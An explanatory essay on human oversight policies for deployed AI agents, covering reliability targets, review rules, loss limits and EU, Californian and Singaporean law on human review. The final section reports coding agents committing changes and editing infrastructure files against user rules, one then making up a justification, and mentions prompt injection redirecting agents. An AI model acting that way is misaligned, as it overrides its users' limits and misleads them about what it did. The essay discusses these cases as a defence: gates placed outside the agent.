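# Human oversight policies for deployed AI agents under a fixed reliability target

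## What an oversight policy decides

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts its plan, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent processing receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the vendor and amount, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. The system then flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap amount, so it pauses and asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive.

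The agent paused because someone had set it up to do so. With other settings, the same agent might have changed the category and tried again, waited for a person to confirm every claim, or filed everything and left an accountant to check a few claims at the end of the month. An oversight policy is the rule that determines when the agent acts alone and when a person approves, checks, corrects or takes over. Much of this rule is set outside the model, in the harness, which is the set of instructions and limits under which the model operates. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how such systems work, treats autonomy as a harness setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and each tool.

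Reliability here means the probability that the human and AI system together complete a case successfully. This definition follows *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Scale AI's framework for deciding whether an agent is fit to deploy. A case is one instance of the work, such as one expense claim. It succeeds if it meets a written criterion, which might require the right amount, the right category and no breach of company rules. If the agent picks the wrong category and an accountant fixes it, the case succeeds, but if the accountant introduces an error into a correct claim, it fails. Chatrath and colleagues argue that being right on 80% of cases doesn't by itself make an agent ready or unready. Its readiness depends on whether the organisation can identify the wrong 20% and send them to a person, and on what that costs.

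### The choices in a policy

An oversight policy decides what triggers human involvement. The trigger is often the type of action. For example, a user of Claude can let it read the calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The trigger can also depend on a score, such as when the agent's stated confidence falls below a threshold. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) sorts triggers by where they come from. The organisation can define them in advance, the agent can ask for help, or an orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) can call for a review when it detects odd behaviour or mounting costs.

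A trigger written in advance fires whether or not the agent recognises a problem, whereas a request from the agent depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. The evidence on how well agents do this is mixed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is encouraging, though Anthropic adds that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. In 35% of the stops, the agent offered the user a choice between approaches, while it sought approval or confirmation before an action in only 11%. An organisation that relies on the agent to decide when to ask will probably receive many more questions about preferences than requests for permission.

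The policy also sets when a person gets involved. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a person can set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the work as it runs, intervene, inspect the finished product or investigate an incident. Each point suits different mistakes. An approval gate, where an action waits for permission, can stop an email before it goes out. A review of the finished result comes too late to stop the email, but it can catch a wrong expense claim before payment. An audit sample, in which people later check a random selection of unreviewed work, is usually too late to rescue the cases it checks, but the organisation can use it to estimate how often cases go wrong. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) spanned this whole range, with some staying involved while the agent worked and others not.

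Approving each action gets harder as tasks get longer, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for long and complex chains of actions. One alternative is to approve a plan. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out, and can still step in later. The timing of oversight also affects how easily an organisation can test a policy. A check after the agent has finished doesn't change what the agent did, so Chatrath and colleagues can try many review rules on the same saved runs. An intervention during a run changes what the agent does next, so each candidate rule needs fresh runs or a simulation.

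An oversight policy also decides who reviews the agent's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the job often falls to the user, who asked for the work and must also supervise it. A policy can instead assign a separate reviewer with expertise, such as a nurse checking an insurance authorisation. The reviewer can also be another program, such as the classifier that Anthropic places in front of its coding agent's tool calls. Under the Singapore document, developers build the means for an agent to pause and ask, and the organisation deploying the agent selects which kinds of oversight to use, based on the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action.

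A reviewer may be able to approve, reject or correct the agent's work, order a retry, escalate the case or take it over. Rejection alone does little for reliability when success requires a completed case. If the accountant can only refuse a wrong claim, the company avoids a bad payment, but the traveller still has no refund, and the case remains a failure until someone corrects it or the agent tries again.

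Finally, an oversight policy decides what happens when nobody answers a request. In the design of Luo and Leon-Garcia, the action stays paused until a person decides, which is safe for a bank transfer but defeats the purpose of an urgent alert. They know of no commonly adopted protocol for how an agent should pause, what the reviewer should see and how work resumes. In their own prototype, a script rather than a person approved every request so that the runs could finish. Runs in its supply-chain scenario averaged 9.3 review pauses, each of which could have stalled the work if it had depended on a person who was unavailable. Instead of waiting, a system could refuse the action after a time limit, go ahead with it, or pass the request to someone else. Going ahead treats silence as consent, which developers seem wary of. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 developers, the median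 answer was that AI work should take effect only after explicit approval. Only 10% of responses were for the level at which the AI proceeds and the developer has an optional veto.

Under one possible policy, the expense agent files claims under 200 euros without human review unless its stated confidence is below 90%. All other claims wait for someone in accounts, who may approve, amend or take over. If they don't answer within two working days, the claim goes to a second person, and no claim is filed just because nobody answered. Each month an auditor draws 50 unreviewed claims at random.

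Writers on agents often summarize all this as a level of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out one such scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Levels are useful in conversation but too coarse for calculating cost or reliability. At the third of the five levels in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), an action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some mitigation. Two companies could both be at that level while one approves thousands of actions a day and the other approves none.

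### Reliability as a floor

An organisation could choose an oversight policy by trading reliability against cost. Suppose the expense agent handles 1,000 claims a month and gets 800 right on its own, a claim reviewed by an accountant is handled correctly 95% of the time, and a wrong claim costs the company 30 euros. Reviewing a claim picked at random raises its chance of success by 15 percentage points, which is worth 4.50 euros. If a review costs 6 euros, the company should review nothing and accept 200 wrong claims a month. If the price falls to 4 euros, it should review every claim, and reliability rises from 80% to 95% only because reviews became cheaper.

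With a floor, the company decides beforehand that at least 90% of claims must have the correct outcome. This number is the reliability target. The price of a review then affects how much the company spends but not the standard it must meet. The company chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that reach the target, which is formally a constrained optimisation problem. If no available policy reaches 90%, the company cannot deploy this agent at that target, however cheap the agent is.

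The floor also explains why the policy should minimise human work. When review comes after the agent has finished, the agent's run costs the company the same under every review rule, and only the number of reviews varies. Reliability above 90% has no extra value, so the cheapest acceptable policy is the one that reaches 90% with the fewest reviews. If the accountant picks claims at random, that takes about 667 reviews out of 1,000 claims. Suppose instead that the agent's stated confidence helps predict errors, and the 400 least confident claims contain 128 of the 200 errors. Reviewing only those 400, which is 267 fewer than with random selection, leaves 72 errors among the unreviewed claims and about 20 among the reviewed ones, for a reliability of roughly 91%.

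Chatrath and colleagues make clear that the policy with the least review costs the least only if every review costs the same. Review effort may vary a lot between cases, and a person who steps in halfway through a task can lengthen or shorten the agent's run. The organisation then has to add up the actual costs. The example also assumes that the accountant does as well on the 400 doubtful claims as on ordinary ones, which is optimistic because a good signal sends the hard cases to review.

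A carelessly chosen reliability floor is open to the objection that it is arbitrary, especially if lowering it from 90% to 89% would halve the bill. But weighing reliability against cost requires a price for each failure, and the 30 euros above was invented. That price is much harder to state for a wrong medical finding or a wrongly refused benefit, and much of the loss falls on people outside the organisation doing the calculation.

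### How people supervised deployed agents in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production*, an ICML paper by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed account of practice. It draws on 306 survey responses and interviews with 20 teams. Its main results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Of these systems, 68% executed at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% executed fewer than five. (The paper gives the first limit as both "at most" and "fewer than" ten.) Human judgment was the most common way to check outputs, used by 74%, while 52% used a language model as a judge.

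Six of the teams interviewed gave their agents read-only access. One of those agents diagnoses faults in running software, writes a bug report and proposes a plan that human engineers carry out. Three other teams confined the agent to a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. People commonly did the final check, including for agents that dealt with outside customers. Two teams had gone further towards the kind of policy described above. A model scored its confidence in each response, responses with low scores went to experts, and people also checked a random share of those with high scores.

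Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring during use. Without known answers, it is hard to estimate a system's reliability before launch, let alone find the least review that reaches a target. The short runs and final checks are not evidence that anyone had worked out how much supervision was enough, although they look like sensible caution.

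The percentages are also uncertain. All survey questions were optional, so the step counts rest on 60 answers and the 74% on 31. Even with random sampling, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points for the 68% and 15 for the 74%, and Pan and colleagues instead recruited through professional networks and practitioner events. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas, and which teams could be interviewed depended on company policy. The 74% refers to a method of evaluation, used in development as well as in deployment, and not to the share of work that people checked. The data were collected from April to November 2025, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading the results as fixed prevalence estimates.

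### Newer figures

Anthropic's February 2026 study covers 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) made by customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. About 73% appeared to have some form of human involvement, 80% had at least one safeguard such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls, which all came from one company's traffic, and Anthropic could not observe any review further downstream.

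Some human involvement was present in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. In the interviews by Pan and colleagues, however, complex tasks produced more errors and often prompted human verification. These findings may both be right, because a person who checks only the final output of a long task is not involved in most of the individual calls.

As Claude Code users gained experience, they also moved from approving actions beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in. Newer users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by a user's 750th session the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

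*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents, 20 of which have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four browser agents require confirmation only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Six products for building company agents can produce agents that start on an event, such as a new email, and run with no person involved. These findings describe what the products allow, which is separate from what people do with them.

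Surveys from 2026 suggest that users remain cautious. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), based on 1,100 responses from late April, 63% of technologists rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Dynatrace, which has an interest in the subject because it sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions. The consultancy Deloitte found that about 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear boundaries between the decisions an agent may make alone and those that need human approval. In the Dynatrace survey, 45% of respondents said they had difficulty drawing that boundary.

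## The reliability target and the decisions the law reserves for people

The expense company wants at least 90% of its claims to come out right at the lowest cost. Chatrath and colleagues state this problem for any agent and any workflow, meaning a repeatable type of work such as processing claims. In slightly simplified notation, the organisation solves

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; C(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi) \ge Y \quad \text{and} \quad \rho(L) \le B$$

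Here $\pi$ is one oversight policy and $\Pi$ is the set of policies the organisation will consider. This set might contain every rule of the form "send a claim to an accountant if the agent's stated confidence is below $t$". $C(\pi)$ is the expected cost of a case under the policy, including the agent's running costs and the cost of human oversight. $R(\pi)$ is the policy's reliability, and $Y$ is the reliability target. $L$ is the loss that a case causes, $\rho$ (rho) is a formula that reduces the distribution of possible losses to one number, and $B$ is the largest value of that number that the organisation tolerates. An organisation that only cares how often cases succeed can drop the condition on losses.

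The reliability of a policy $\pi$ is the average score of its cases, $R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[u]$, where $u = 1$ if a case succeeds and $u = 0$ if it fails. The average covers both the mix of cases that arrive and the randomness in how the agent and the reviewers handle them. The same policy can therefore have a different reliability in a month full of taxi receipts than in a month full of conference trips, even if neither the agent nor the accountant has changed, so the organisation has to specify which population of cases the target covers.

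### When no policy reaches the target

The feasible set consists of the policies in $\Pi$ that satisfy all the conditions. If it is empty, spending more on the same kind of review may not help.

Suppose the expense company raises its target to 97%. As before, the agent gets 800 of 1,000 claims right, and an accountant handles 95% of reviewed claims correctly. The 400 claims with the lowest stated confidence contain 128 errors, the next 400 contain 68, and the 200 with the highest confidence contain 4. If the accountant reviews everything, 950 claims are right. If the accountant skips the 200 most confident claims, 196 of those and 760 of the reviewed claims are right, for a total of 956. The agent is more accurate than the accountant on those 200 claims, so reviewing them slightly lowers the total. With these three groups, the highest reliability the company can get from this agent and this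 accountant is 95.6%.

The company can then enlarge $\Pi$, for example by having a second accountant check the hardest claims. It can also change the workflow by requiring itemised receipts or by keeping hotel claims away from the agent. Removing hotel claims changes the population that the target describes, and the company still has to pay someone to process them. If none of this works, the company shouldn't deploy the agent at that target. It could lower the target to 95%, but a target chosen to match the agent's test results doesn't constrain deployment. The company should therefore be able to justify a lower target without citing those results.

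An empty feasible set also rules out only the policies that were evaluated, so Chatrath and colleagues conclude only that no policy *in the evaluated class* supports the target. If the class contains only confidence thresholds, the result does not show whether rules that use the type of claim would meet the target.

### What counts as a success

A reliability target of 90% means little until the organisation defines what counts as a success. Chatrath and colleagues split the assessment into two stages. An evaluator first measures several aspects of a run, such as whether the agent answered correctly, cited adequate evidence and followed the required procedure. A success criterion, fixed in advance, then turns these measurements into a pass or a fail. The organisation keeps the measurements to help it find out why cases fail, but only the pass or fail enters the reliability figure.

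Their running example is an agent that audits hospital records to answer questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to establish the patient's baseline creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function) from a specified hierarchy of sources, find the time of the scan, follow the creatinine values afterwards, check for chronic dialysis, apply the clinical definition and cite the record. An agent that looked at the wrong 48 hours could still answer "no" and be right by luck. That run would count as a success if the criterion covered only the verdict, but as a failure if it also covered the time window and the evidence.

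The stricter criterion gives a lower number for the same agent. If the verdict is right in 80% of cases, and the evidence is adequate in 90% of those, reliability falls from 80% to 72%. Both figures are correct, but an organisation can't apply a target written for one criterion to the other. The criterion also has to cover less obvious cases, such as when the audit agent answers that the record lacks the necessary data. That answer should count as a success if the data are missing and as a failure if the agent didn't look hard enough.

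A usable target for the expense agent might be that at least 90% of the claims submitted in a calendar month are closed within five working days, with the right amount paid under the right category and no breach of the travel policy. Claims still open after five working days would count as failures. Two senior accountants would grade the claims without knowing which ones a person had reviewed.

### The unit and the source of the number

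This target measures reliability per claim. The company could also have measured it per action, business trip or traveller, and the choice changes the number. Suppose each claim takes ten actions, each action succeeds 99.5% of the time, and failures are independent. About 95% of claims then succeed, and about 45% of travellers who file twelve claims a year get at least one wrong claim. The company could still truthfully advertise 99.5% reliability by counting actions. The best unit is usually the smallest piece of work whose failure somebody outside the system would notice, which here is the claim.

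Measuring reliability by counting claims can still hide poor service to one group. If 5% of claims have receipts in a language the agent reads badly, and only 60% of these are handled correctly, overall reliability is still 90% as long as about 91.6% of the other claims are handled correctly. An organisation that objects to this can add a separate floor for the group, $R_g(\pi) \ge Y_g$. Each added floor shrinks the feasible set, and it raises the cost of the cheapest policy unless that policy already met the floor.

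The company can base the target on how well people do the same work. It gives accountants a sample of past claims to process without the agent, and grades their results by the same criterion. If they get 93% right, a 90% target would allow lower accuracy than travellers get now. There may be a good reason, such as payment in one day instead of two weeks, but someone should have to state it. The accountants should work at their normal pace during the comparison, because people who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual. Errors can also differ in seriousness even when the error rates are equal. Accountants might make typing mistakes of a few euros, while the agent occasionally pays a claim twice.

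An existing contract may set the reliability target. Otherwise, the organisation can work backwards from how many failures it can correct. If the accounts department can handle 50 complaints a month out of 1,000 claims, the target is 95%, provided that travellers notice and report the errors.

### Reliability over many steps

When a task needs all $n$ steps to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the task succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds with probability $0.99^{20} = 0.818$, and a 69-step task succeeds about half the time.

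An organisation with a target for the whole task has to work backwards to the reliability each step needs. For 20 steps to succeed together 99% of the time, each needs a reliability of $0.99^{1/20} = 0.9995$, or about one failure in 2,000 steps. Raising the task's reliability from 82% to 99% therefore requires a 20-fold cut in the error rate per step. Most of the production systems that Pan and colleagues surveyed ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Ten steps at 99% each give about 90% for the whole run, which may be one reason teams keep runs short, though the survey doesn't show that they made this calculation.

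Independence is a strong assumption, and it can fail in both directions. Errors often cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, with 99.9% reliability per step, and the other 10% are hard, with 90.9%. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but 20-step tasks succeed about 90% of the time instead of 82%, because most errors occur in hard tasks that would probably have failed anyway. Agents can also notice and repair their own errors. If an agent repairs 80% of them, its effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and 96% of 20-step tasks succeed.

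The simple power is too optimistic when the agent gets worse as the task goes on, for instance because its record of earlier work becomes long and confusing. If the first ten steps each succeed 99% of the time and the last ten only 97%, the task succeeds 67% of the time. A team that measured only the opening steps would have predicted 82%. The formula that always holds multiplies conditional probabilities:

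$$P(\text{all succeed}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{all earlier steps succeeded})$$

These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate separately, so it's safer to run whole tasks and count how many succeed, and to use the power formula only for a rough idea of how demanding a target is.

### Limits on severe losses

Every failure counts the same in a reliability figure. Suppose a company is choosing between two policies, P and Q, for an agent that pays suppliers. Under either policy, 100 of every 10,000 payments go wrong. Under P, each failure costs 1,000 euros. Under Q, 99 of the failures cost only 100 euros each, but in the other one the agent pays a fraudster and the company loses 90,100 euros.

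| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 99% | 99% |
| Average loss per payment | 10 euros | 10 euros |
| Average loss over the worst 1% of payments | 1,000 euros | 1,000 euros |
| Average loss over the worst 0.1% of payments | 1,000 euros | 9,100 euros |

The two policies have the same reliability and the same average loss, so the company cannot learn about the fraud from either figure. This is the reason for the condition $\rho(L) \le B$, and Chatrath and colleagues mention two forms it can take.

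One is a cap on the probability of a severe event, known as a chance constraint. The company might require that at most one payment in a million loses more than 50,000 euros. P passes and Q fails, because the rate under Q is one in 10,000. The cap is easier to judge over a period of time. At 10,000 payments a year, a rate of one in a million means about a 1% chance of at least one such loss in the year, and a rate of one in 10,000 means a 63% chance. Both figures again assume independence. If a single forged supplier record could divert a whole day's payments, the company should define $L$ as the loss per day.

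A chance constraint ignores how far a loss goes beyond the limit, so it treats 60,000 euros and 60 million euros as equally bad. Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) takes the size into account. At level $\alpha$, it is the average loss over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases. Formally,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L - t,\, 0)]}{1-\alpha} \right\}$$

For Q at the 99.9% level, the worst 0.1% of payments is ten in 10,000. One of them loses 90,100 euros and nine lose 100 euros each, so the average loss is 9,100 euros. The formula gives the same answer with $t = 100$. If the company sets $B$ at 5,000 euros, P is acceptable and Q is not.

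At the 99% level, the tail contains all 100 failures, so P and Q again look identical. CVaR distinguishes them only when the tail is narrower than the overall failure rate, so an organisation that copies a customary level from finance may learn nothing from CVaR.

Both limits are hard to check on test cases. In a trial of 500 payments under Q, there is a 95% chance that the large loss never occurs, in which case Q would look better than P. (Statistical qualification covers how much evidence is enough.) A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting losses directly. If the bank refuses any payment above 5,000 euros from the agent's account, no single payment can lose more than that, although many small payments together still can.

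### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

A legal rule about human oversight acts as a constraint rather than a cost. The rule removes non-compliant policies from $\Pi$ before the organisation compares prices, however cheap and reliable those policies are.

The EU AI Act's main oversight duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider (the company that supplies the system) must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be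 able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system in a safe state. They have to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14 sets no review rate or reliability figure. It requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which leaves the deployer a lot of freedom. A hiring agent whose output nobody can override would plainly not comply. But a policy that sends 10% of decisions to a person and one that sends 60% could both comply, and the deployer can choose between them on cost.

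The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is much more specific. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Acting on 1,000 matches therefore requires at least 2,000 confirmations, even if the system is nearly always right. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. These areas include many of the most contentious uses of the technology.

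The word "separately" matters for reliability. If each person misses 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false matches get past both. If they see the same blurred image and the second person knows the first has already agreed, the joint miss rate could be close to 10%.

None of these duties applies yet. The original Act would have applied them to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. For AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although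 providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether the requirements cover an agent already in use may depend on whether replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant change of design.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a loan or a benefit would normally count as such a decision, but sorting a support ticket would not.

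An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The oversight policy for such an agent must therefore let the affected person request human review, however confident the agent was. The organisation doesn't control how many people request review, which makes $C(\pi)$ harder to predict. The European Commission proposed a rewording of Article 22 in November 2025, so organisations should check the current text before relying on an exception.

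An obvious way around the article is to have an employee approve whatever the system produces. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a related workaround in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated their score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the score was poor. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score, and the agency, which could, would be outside the article.

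The judgment concerns an agency and a lender, and it doesn't specify how thorough a review must be to count as human involvement. Guidelines from European data protection authorities, revised in 2018, are more specific. Under them, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A benefits office whose staff accept 99.8% of an agent's refusals after a few seconds each would have trouble showing that people were deciding. However, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they weren't, since the agent may be right.

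### California's law on dismissal and discipline

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, is more explicit about what the person must do. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Its definition of such a system covers software that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgment, so an agent that recommends dismissals would probably fall under it. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney described the bill as the first of its kind in the United States. The law becomes operative on 1 July 2027.

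An employer that relies *primarily* on the system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employee also receives written notice that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, with contact details for someone who can explain more.

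An employer can't use the output if the reviewer doubts it, and a signature without corroboration isn't enough. The weak point is that the duty to corroborate applies only when the employer relies "primarily" on the system, and the statute doesn't define that word. An employer could claim that the agent's recommendation was only one factor among several, so the duty never arose. The law partly addresses this by requiring the employer, once someone shows that it used a system for the decision, to prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it complied. The law also doesn't cover employers whose collective bargaining agreement explicitly waives it and provides protection from algorithmic management.

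The civil penalty is 500 dollars per violation, which may be less than a proper investigation costs. An organisation that counted the penalty as a cost in $C(\pi)$ might conclude that breaking the law is the cheapest policy. Apart from the ethical problem, that calculation would omit the injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees that the statute also allows.

### Guidance from the Monetary Authority of Singapore

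The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. The guidelines are supervisory expectations, not statute, so institutions have more room to argue for their own approach than under the EU and Californian laws. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026), the guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and list human oversight among the controls an institution should apply in proportion to its risks. Institutions should meet the expectations in two phases, from 7 October 2027 and by 7 October 2028.

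Under the guidelines, the board and senior management should set the institution's risk appetite, which makes them responsible for $Y$ and $B$ in the notation above. If an institution can't bring the risks of another company's AI service within that appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. This is close to the advice for an empty feasible set. How strict the controls need to be depends on the use. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), risk assessments should consider how much autonomy the institution has given the system, and credit decisions and insurance underwriting call for stricter controls. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings.

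MAS has said less about agents and plans to consult on further guidance in 2027. In July 2026 it published the SAFR framework (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime), which covers what an agent may do, how a system assesses a proposed action before it runs, and which records the institution keeps. According to Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*, one use of SAFR is to let agents make routine payments within a predefined mandate, which is an oversight policy based on the type of action. But SAFR creates no obligations. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

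### Whether a required sign-off does any good

Critics of mandatory oversight object that a reviewer can approve everything without looking, which adds cost without improving reliability. This may even do harm if the organisation relaxes other safeguards because a person is nominally in charge, or if that person takes the blame for decisions they had no real chance to judge. Wei You Pan, who works for the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a human in the loop is not a sufficient control by itself, and that banks should ask which risk each checkpoint reduces. MongoDB sells to companies that build agents, but his argument doesn't depend on that.

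The reply is that a sign-off serves purposes besides reliability. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may want a person they can ask for reasons, who had the power to decide otherwise and who has to answer for the result. A signature records who that person was. Pan partly agrees, allowing that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes.

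I find this reply convincing only where the reviewer had enough information, time and authority to refuse.

Someone who reviewed a decision in thirty seconds without access to the file can be named afterwards as the reviewer, but can't explain the decision. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly says that oversight under the AI Act depends on the overseer having enough AI literacy, training and authority to notice problems. California's duty to corroborate comes closest to writing such conditions into law.

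Regulators also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to empirical studies of whether oversight works in practice. A checklist takes few resources, but ineffective oversight can pass it if there is a stop button and the staff have attended the training. An empirical study can reveal that the oversight is ineffective, but it takes far more resources, and Article 14 sets no threshold for how many errors overseers have to catch.

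An organisation can act before regulators settle this. It can include every legally required review in the policy and count the review's full cost, but credit the review only with the measured improvement in reliability. If that improvement is zero, the review stays because it is legally required, and the organisation has to reach $Y$ by other means.

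## Which actions need approval before they run

The law requires human approval for only a few kinds of action. The organisation has to decide which other actions need approval before they run. It can't require approval for every action, because an agent may take thousands a day and most are harmless.

### Sorting actions into tiers

Requiring approval is most useful when a mistake can't be repaired, so organisations usually sort actions by reversibility. If the expense agent files a hotel bill under the wrong category, an accountant can change it next week. If it pays the wrong person, getting the money back depends on that person's cooperation. The size of the possible damage matters even for reversible actions, since restoring a deleted database from a backup may take a day's work. Effects on outsiders count for more because a customer may act on a wrong email before anyone corrects it.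 Finally, the permissions an action uses limit the damage it can do. For example, an agent with a read-only key can't delete a record.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agent systems, turns similar properties into a risk score. Reading public data scores low, while handling secrets or personal data scores high, as does anything that could affect critical infrastructure or several customers at once. The system runs an action only if its score is below a limit that depends on how much the system currently trusts the agent. Scoring an action by its riskiest property is safer than averaging across properties, which can understate the risk. A payment to a stranger, for example, would get a lower average because it involves little sensitive data.

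The sorting then has to become a rule that a program can apply. Four rules cover most cases, shown here for the expense agent:

| Rule | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | Read receipts, look up the travel policy, draft a claim | Nothing changes outside the draft |
| Run and notify | Change a claim's category, file a claim under 200 euros | An accountant can reverse it before payment |
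| Ask | File a larger claim, change a traveller's bank account | Money may go to the wrong person |
| Forbid | Delete payment records, change the agent's own permissions | No expense claim requires it |

Notification only helps if someone reads it while the action is still reversible. If the bank sends payments at six in the evening, a notice sent at noon leaves the afternoon to object, but after six it only serves as a record. Forbidding an action takes no review time, but the organisation loses out in the occasional case where the action would have been right.

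An action's name is often not enough to decide whether it needs approval, because a rule that permits a command by name permits it whatever it does in a given project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that cleans up a software project and rebuilds it. In one project the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code and its history because the project's build file defines "clean" differently.

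An organisation can also move an action to a lower tier by making it less dangerous. If deleted files stay in a recovery folder for 30 days, deletion may no longer need approval. Keeping the files is often cheaper than paying someone to approve each deletion.

Tiers can also get looser over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered every Python script, which in practice permits almost anything. The users probably just wanted fewer interruptions, but their rules also changed their security policy.

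### Why the gate must be outside the agent

The simplest way to require approval is to write "always ask before paying" in the agent's instructions. But the agent then decides whether to follow the rule, so nothing stops the payment when it doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists reports from Claude Code users whose written rules failed. In one, the agent saved changes to the project's history despite a rule against it, then made up a justification. In another, rules dropped out as a long session filled the model's context window. In a third, the agent edited infrastructure files even though the user had written more than 30 pages of rules, including one that required explicit permission. These are complaints that users chose to file, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

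An agent may act without approval even when its instructions tell it to ask. OpenAI, which develops the coding agent Codex, points out that the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. The agent also receives its instructions as text, like everything else it reads, so a web page can contain text that redirects it (a prompt injection). An agent that follows this text may ignore the rule about asking.

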